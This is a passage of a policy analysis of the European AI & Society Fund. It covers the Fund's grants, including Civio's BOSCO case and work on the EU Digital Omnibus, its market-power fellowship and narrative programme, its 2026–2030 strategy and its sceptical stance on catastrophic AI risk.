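In *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), Civio read the judgment broadly, telling readers that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. That is close to what the court decided. It held that automated decisions require enough information to understand how a system works, and that this may "on occasion" include access to the source code. The court ordered the government to give BOSCO's code to Civio, but did not order ministries to publish all their software. Ministries can still refuse a request if they show a specific risk that outweighs the public interest, but they can no longer expect to win in Spain simply by mentioning security or intellectual property.

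The Fund paid for only a small part of this case, which was already two years old when the Fund opened. Civio's Build grant of €40,250, which ran from 2024 to December 2025, supported its general work on government algorithms while it prepared and argued the final appeal. Civio named litigation as one of several methods it would use, but none of the grant was earmarked for BOSCO. General funding is still useful in a case like this, because the Supreme Court left each side to pay its own costs even though Civio won.

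The Fund renewed Civio's support in 2026, partly for new cases that build on the ruling. Another funder, the Digital Freedom Fund, has given Civio €25,000 to find out whether public bodies comply with the ruling. Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests about algorithms in social security and the public employment service. Those requests will be a better test of the precedent than BOSCO's code.

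The victory fits awkwardly with the fund's stated priority of enforcing new AI law. Civio won with a transparency law that was more than a decade old, and many people would not call BOSCO AI because it applies fixed eligibility rules and does not learn from data.

### Urgent grants and Hungary's Pride marches

In 2025 the Fund set up the €10,000 Collective Action Fund to pay for joint work at short notice. Several grantees used it to respond to AI surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban the marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The AI Act's bans had taken effect the month before. They restrict live facial recognition more than its use on recorded footage, so whether the police could legally use the software depended partly on when they ran it.

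The European AI & Society Fund gives this as an example of rapid response, but in its account of the year it does not name the organisations or describe what they achieved. The amount would not cover a lawsuit, but it could pay for a legal opinion, some travel or a few weeks of someone's time.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reopen the AI Act before most of its rules for high-risk systems had started. The Digital Omnibus was two proposals, one for the AI Act and one for data protection and other digital laws. The AI proposal would delay the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. It would also make three changes that worried the Fund's grantees:

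- A developer whose product fell into a high-risk category, but who judged that it was not actually risky, would no longer have to enter it in a public EU register.
- Companies could process sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation, more freely in order to look for bias in their systems.
- Lighter rules for small firms would extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million.

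The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for other funders, warned that the first change would let companies certify themselves as low-risk without any oversight. A heading on the third change says that most AI firms would be "exempt from AI Act obligations", but the text beneath it describes only lighter rules.

Supporters of the Omnibus had a serious argument. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the purpose of the Omnibus as reducing the burden of regulation and dealing with acknowledged problems in putting the Act into practice. The standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and some governments had not yet chosen their supervisors. Companies facing the August deadline would have had to guess what compliance meant, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies more. There is also a reasonable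 case for the change on sensitive data, because it is hard to find out whether a system treats Muslims or gay people worse without knowing who they are. The Fund accepted that the EU's technology rules are "complex, overlapping and difficult to comply with", but it denied that the Omnibus would fix this and argued that rewriting new laws created more uncertainty for business.

The delay is the easiest part to defend on these grounds, but late standards do not justify letting a company exempt itself without public disclosure.

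Grantees had begun to object before the Omnibus was proposed. Amnesty International had by then published *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, a joint statement by 127 organisations. Groups then worked through some 300 pages of technical text, sought allies among national governments and joined environmental and labour campaigners, in whose fields the Commission was also "simplifying" laws. A joint appeal against the wider simplification programme had 470 signatories.

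The Fund paid an independent legal academic to analyse which provisions of the AI Act most needed defending, and gave the results to grantees for their meetings with officials. This was a sensible use of a pooled fund, because dozens of organisations needed the same analysis. The Fund also brought grantees and funders together to plan strategy, and in February 2026 it held a briefing for donors on the Omnibus. But according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers*, the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels in a month than the roughly €4 million the Fund put into the field in all of 2025.

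Parliament and the governments agreed a text on 7 May 2026. In a joint statement on Amnesty International's site, several current and former grantees, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, asked lawmakers to reject it. Lawmakers passed the text, and the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

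Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or welfare decisions, and in 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law also lets companies use sensitive data more freely to counter bias and gives the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It keeps the relief for mid-sized companies. In March the Fund had expected Parliament to keep the register in a looser form, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists registration among the parts of the Act that the law changes.

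The campaigners did gain two new bans. From 2 December 2026, the law prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Fund's briefing traces the push for a ban on sexual deepfakes to the Grok scandal. An independent guide to the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, points out that the number of banned practices rose from eight to ten and that nothing already in force was rolled back. Amnesty and its allies say that the law weakens the Act. They and the guide can both be right, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules before they came into force.

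One of the Fund's suggestions for the accountability grants was to prepare complaints about high-risk systems for when the AI Act applied. The projects must finish by December 2026, but because of the delay, most of those complaints will not be possible until a year later. Many of the 15 projects had chosen to use other laws, including the Digital Services Act, data protection, labour law and freedom of information. The second half of the Omnibus, which was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, would amend the data protection regulation.

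## Grants on corporate power and public narratives, and the 2026–2030 strategy

Vera Franz, an independent adviser to foundations, led the creation of the Fund's fellowship on market power in AI. In *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back against tech oligarchy*, she argued that a handful of technology firms have the political power to block any safeguards governments introduce, and that they were already lobbying to unpick the AI Act. The Fund's strategy for 2026–2030 puts this argument at the centre of all its work.

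### The AI and Market Power fellowship

In November 2024 the Fund awarded €450,000 in fellowships to eight teams with 14 members in all, or about €56,000 a team. Applicants could ask for up to $70,000, according to the Fund's *Call for proposals*. Open Society Foundations supported the programme, and the Institute of International Education, an American non-profit, administered it.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024) says the fellowship aims to investigate the "political economy" of large AI systems, or who controls them and who profits. Suggested topics included partnerships between AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power, and ways to challenge dominant firms. The Fund wanted researchers to analyse primary evidence.

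Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinational companies, examined which companies 12 leading generative AI start-ups depended on. Euronews (2025) reported that 11 of the 12 used Nvidia's hardware to build and run their systems. The start-ups also needed to rent large amounts of computing power in the cloud. Silva concluded that they look like challengers but are "built on foundations laid by Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft".

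David Widder studied how cloud companies' investments in AI developers tie the developers to the investors' own cloud services. Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti worked on a proposed market in training data that would make AI companies pay journalists and other creators for material they now use without permission. Another team explored whether publicly organised, open cloud computing could be an alternative to the big providers. Other projects covered military AI, energy markets and the use of AI to design biological materials.

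According to the European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, the fellows jointly concluded that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud, dominate the distribution of AI models and shape start-ups through investment. Customers find it harder to leave over time. The fellows also warned that "sovereign AI" programmes, in which governments pay for their own AI capacity, could strengthen the same companies. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* supports this warning, finding that the largest cloud companies are likely to gain from Europe's planned expansion of cloud computing unless policy is more closely targeted.

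In a *Funders' briefing* on digital sovereignty, the Fund cautioned that AI "made in Europe" could repeat the large American companies' approach, and it urged foundations to help civil society influence that debate.

Some economists see the market differently. In *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working*, Curry, Haraj Touzani and colleagues (2025) accept that authorities should monitor the market but say they should act only on clear evidence of harm, because early intervention could discourage innovation. Curry and Haraj Touzani were due to discuss the findings at a conference of CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. In *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, the German think tank cep revisits its warning from two years earlier that high fixed costs and the difficulty of switching suppliers could concentrate the market. It finds that events have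 confirmed some of its predictions and complicated others, with AI start-ups raising $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025.

Silva's research helps explain how both sides can be partly right. Investors may back many new companies that all buy chips and computing from the same few suppliers. But dependence on a supplier doesn't prove that the supplier has abused its position, and a competition authority would need that proof before it could punish anyone.

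In its mid-2024 strategy update, the European AI & Society Fund said the fellowship would succeed if it produced new insights useful to relevant audiences, and if the fellows learned from one another and made connections in the wider field. The fellowship probably met this standard, but it was an easy one because it didn't require any regulator to act on the research.

### What the new strategy changes

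The Steering Committee adopted *Strategy 2026-2030* in December 2025, and the Fund launched it in January 2026. The strategy starts from the claim that "a small number of tech giants" have captured the direction of AI and are using it to gain wealth and entrench their power. The Fund wants to "reclaim" that direction for people, society and the planet.

The 2026–2030 strategy has three objectives. The first is to strengthen the community of technology and social justice groups so that it can influence AI by shaping public debate, setting the policy agenda and holding companies and governments to account. The second is to increase funding for these groups, from a wider range of funders and without corporate ties. The third is to improve strategy and coordination among the groups and the foundations that fund them.

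The Fund will continue to give both flexible and targeted grants, and it is exploring new programmes on climate, labour and what it calls the social fabric. In March 2026 it was still interviewing people and mapping existing work in these areas. The climate work might build on concerns the Fund has already raised. In May it held a funders' briefing called "Debunking the AI Climate Hoax", and it has warned that investors may put another €176 billion into European data centres over five years.

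The Network of European Foundations describes the strategy as moving the Fund from "an ecosystem enabler to a strategic actor". An enabler gives organisations money and training and leaves them to decide what to do, whereas a strategic actor forms its own view of the problem and tries to organise others around it. The Fund has started to do this by inviting civil society leaders to a strategy retreat in June 2026 and commissioning research on how the public and the media talk about AI. This is a real change from 2024, when the Fund promised to put grantees "in the driving seat".

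The European AI & Society Fund's account of the problem has also narrowed. In 2024 it blamed technology companies for taking control of AI and state institutions for using it without adequate safeguards, often on the most vulnerable people. In its 2026 launch statement, the fund attacks the companies at length but does not mention governments' own use of AI. Yet some of its grantees' best-known work has challenged governments, including Civio's lawsuit over the BOSCO program.

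### From human dignity to corporate power

Catherine Miller's public writing shows how the Fund reached this position. *Let's make sure AI serves a collective purpose*, her 2023 essay for Porticus, one of the Fund's partners, started from human dignity. Most of its examples were of discrimination, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that rejected women because it had learned from the company's past hiring. Miller already called AI a political issue and worried about the power of the companies that make it. But she also praised its uses in medicine and said the goal was "not to banish technology". She had high hopes for regulation, and thought that if laws improved people's experience of technology, people would start to believe that the balance of power was shifting.

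By the start of 2024, the Fund was looking beyond regulation. In *Meeting the AI challenge in 2024*, Miller made "the question of power" central to the year's work. OpenAI's leadership crisis had just ended, leaving Microsoft, its main investor, with more influence. Miller wanted civil society to work on competition law and new economic models for AI. The Fund's call for market power fellows followed in May.

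A year later, Miller (2025) took a much harsher tone in *Turning the tide on AI*, calling the American model of AI "rotten" and accusing "tech titans" of exaggerating what AI could do to attract investment. Ten months before the Omnibus, Miller already saw a "huge anti-regulatory push in Brussels". When Evelyne Paradis joined as co-director in 2026, the Fund quoted her as saying that present choices about "technology and power" would shape societies for generations.

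### Building Narrative Power

The strategy's first new grant programme is about "narratives", the stories through which people understand a technology. Grantees had told the Fund that some of these stories made their work much harder, especially the idea that regulation stifles innovation. Other such stories are that AI is inevitable and that it will solve climate change.

The Fund supported research by Rootcause, which found that people from the technology industry dominate media coverage of AI and that the coverage mostly presents AI in ways that suit them. A second study, with Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab, used interviews, roundtables and a survey to examine whether civil society could offer an alternative. The Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* reports that organisations were keen to try but had few communications specialists and lacked a positive vision of AI. Years of criticising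 harmful systems had left people unsure what campaigners wanted instead, and participants thought this encouraged fatalism. They also warned that legal victories might not last if public beliefs didn't change.

In July 2026 the Fund opened Building Narrative Power, with a budget of €2 million. That is twice what it had planned for Writing New Narratives in 2024. The new grants go up to €150,000, and the Fund expects to make 15 at most. They cover three subjects that, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals*, the public already cares about:

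- **Data centres.** The EU aims to triple their number in five to seven years, and people across the political spectrum have organised over pollution, energy prices and access to the electricity grid.
- **Jobs.** In one recent study, 57 per cent of the public was concerned about how AI will change employment. People on lower incomes were more worried.
- **Young people.** Debate has centred on social media bans, with less attention to AI in education, friendships and future careers, or to what young people themselves want.

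Organisations in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland could apply, alone or in coalitions of up to three. The Fund excluded organisations in the United Kingdom and the Western Balkans. For-profit companies could apply with a non-profit project. The European AI & Society Fund's *Building Narrative Power* rules out any organisation that will receive other money from the Fund in 2027, which excludes the 14 groups whose core grants the Fund had just renewed. The Fund wanted to find new organisations, but GFMD's *Building Narrative Power* notes that applicants needed previous experience of narrative work because the programme is short.

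| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First applications due | 31 August 2026 |
| About 25 applicants invited to submit full proposals | 19 October 2026 |
| Full proposals due | 16 November 2026 |
| Decisions | 14 December 2026 |
| Grants start | February 2027 |
| All work finished | September 2028 |

The Fund had closed the call and announced no winners by late October, in line with this timetable.

### Can anyone measure a changed narrative?

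The Fund's earlier tests for narrative work would not show whether that work changed anyone's mind. In 2024, the Fund planned to look for signs that communications skills in the field had "begun to grow" and that groups had developed new ways of framing AI and started to use them.

The new programme is more demanding because grantees must test messages on specific audiences, with a particular goal for change. A survey can compare people who saw a message with people who did not. It is much harder to show that public opinion on AI has changed across a country, or that a €150,000 project caused the change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that heavy news coverage and warnings from famous figures since ChatGPT had increased public interest in regulating AI. If that much publicity had so little visible effect, a national poll is unlikely to detect the effect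 of a few small projects. The Fund might do better to repeat Rootcause's media study in 2028 and check whether campaigners influenced particular decisions, such as the conditions attached to a new data centre.

The grants are also at odds with the research, in which participants complained that short-term funding, which required immediate measurable results, drew them away from the slow work of changing beliefs. The Fund's grants last 20 months at most, and it warns against relying on renewal. It presents the programme as a way of learning what works, which is a reasonable use of a first round, though it is less reasonable to expect the round itself to shift a narrative.

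### Whether the diagnosis leaves room for everyone

Core grants let a funder with a firm political view support a varied field, because a group working on disability rights or policing can use one without adopting the Fund's analysis of technology companies. According to the Fund's *Annual report 2025*, more than half of the organisations it supported that year worked on social or environmental justice. The focus on narratives also came partly from grantees.

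But targeted funding is now larger, and the narrative programme alone has a bigger budget than the latest two-year round of core renewals. The Fund has also settled some political questions in advance. For example, it wants projects on data centres to move communities "beyond a strategy of resistance", which may not suit a town that does not want a data centre.

Some groups' interests are not entirely opposed to those of large companies. Catherine Naughton of the European Disability Forum told the European AI & Society Fund that disabled people experience "the extreme benefits and harms of AI", so they have reason to want more of some AI products and protection from others. Few applicants for the accountability grants chose to work on the dominance of large technology firms, and some of the others may have considered different problems more urgent.

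### Catastrophic risk

The Fund's published objectives do not mention catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of highly capable AI systems. Its statements on the subject are mostly sceptical. It excluded "hypothetical future risks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from its accountability grants. In January 2025, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI, Miller advised treating "such prophesies with caution". In 2026 the Fund cited a warning by the AI company Anthropic about the dangers of its Mythos model as an example of a story that brings technology companies money and power.

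That may be a fair account of the warning's commercial effect, but the warning could still be true, because a company can profit from describing a real danger. AI systems have also become far more capable since Miller wrote. By November 2026 the European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping AI to better serve society* described the aim as AI that is "safe and fair for everyone", but did not explain what "safe" covers.

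There are good arguments for concentrating on present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that has received grants from the Fund, says in a position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It argues that attention to superintelligence weakens governance when highly capable models already need rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the tactical argument that campaigners may win more support for regulation by discussing harms closer to home, because people react badly to talk of extinction. If Franz is right that dominant companies can block safeguards, reducing their power would also help to protect against catastrophes.

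The opposing case rests on the size of the possible loss. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarises this case before answering it: if AI more capable than people does not share human goals, the result could be human extinction or subjugation, which would outweigh every other problem. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) adds that the greater the potential damage, the less evidence anyone should need before taking a risk seriously. The concern extends beyond industry. The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) describes a statement, signed by researchers and company executives, that called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that in early 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell took part in a meeting on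 catastrophic risk at the European Parliament, and about 100 people demonstrated outside.

A more practical objection is that the Fund has committed itself to one forecast until 2030. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes five ways AI could develop and warns policymakers against betting heavily on any one of them. The Fund's strategy is well suited to "Big AI", the scenario in which a few companies dominate, but has little to offer in "Takeoff", in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

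A fund this small has to specialise, and choosing subjects its grantees understand is sensible. But it could give some attention to loss of control without abandoning its diagnosis. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits the companies that sign it to assessing that risk in their most advanced models. Checking whether they do so properly would be the same kind of work that the Fund already supports through its grants for enforcing the AI Act.
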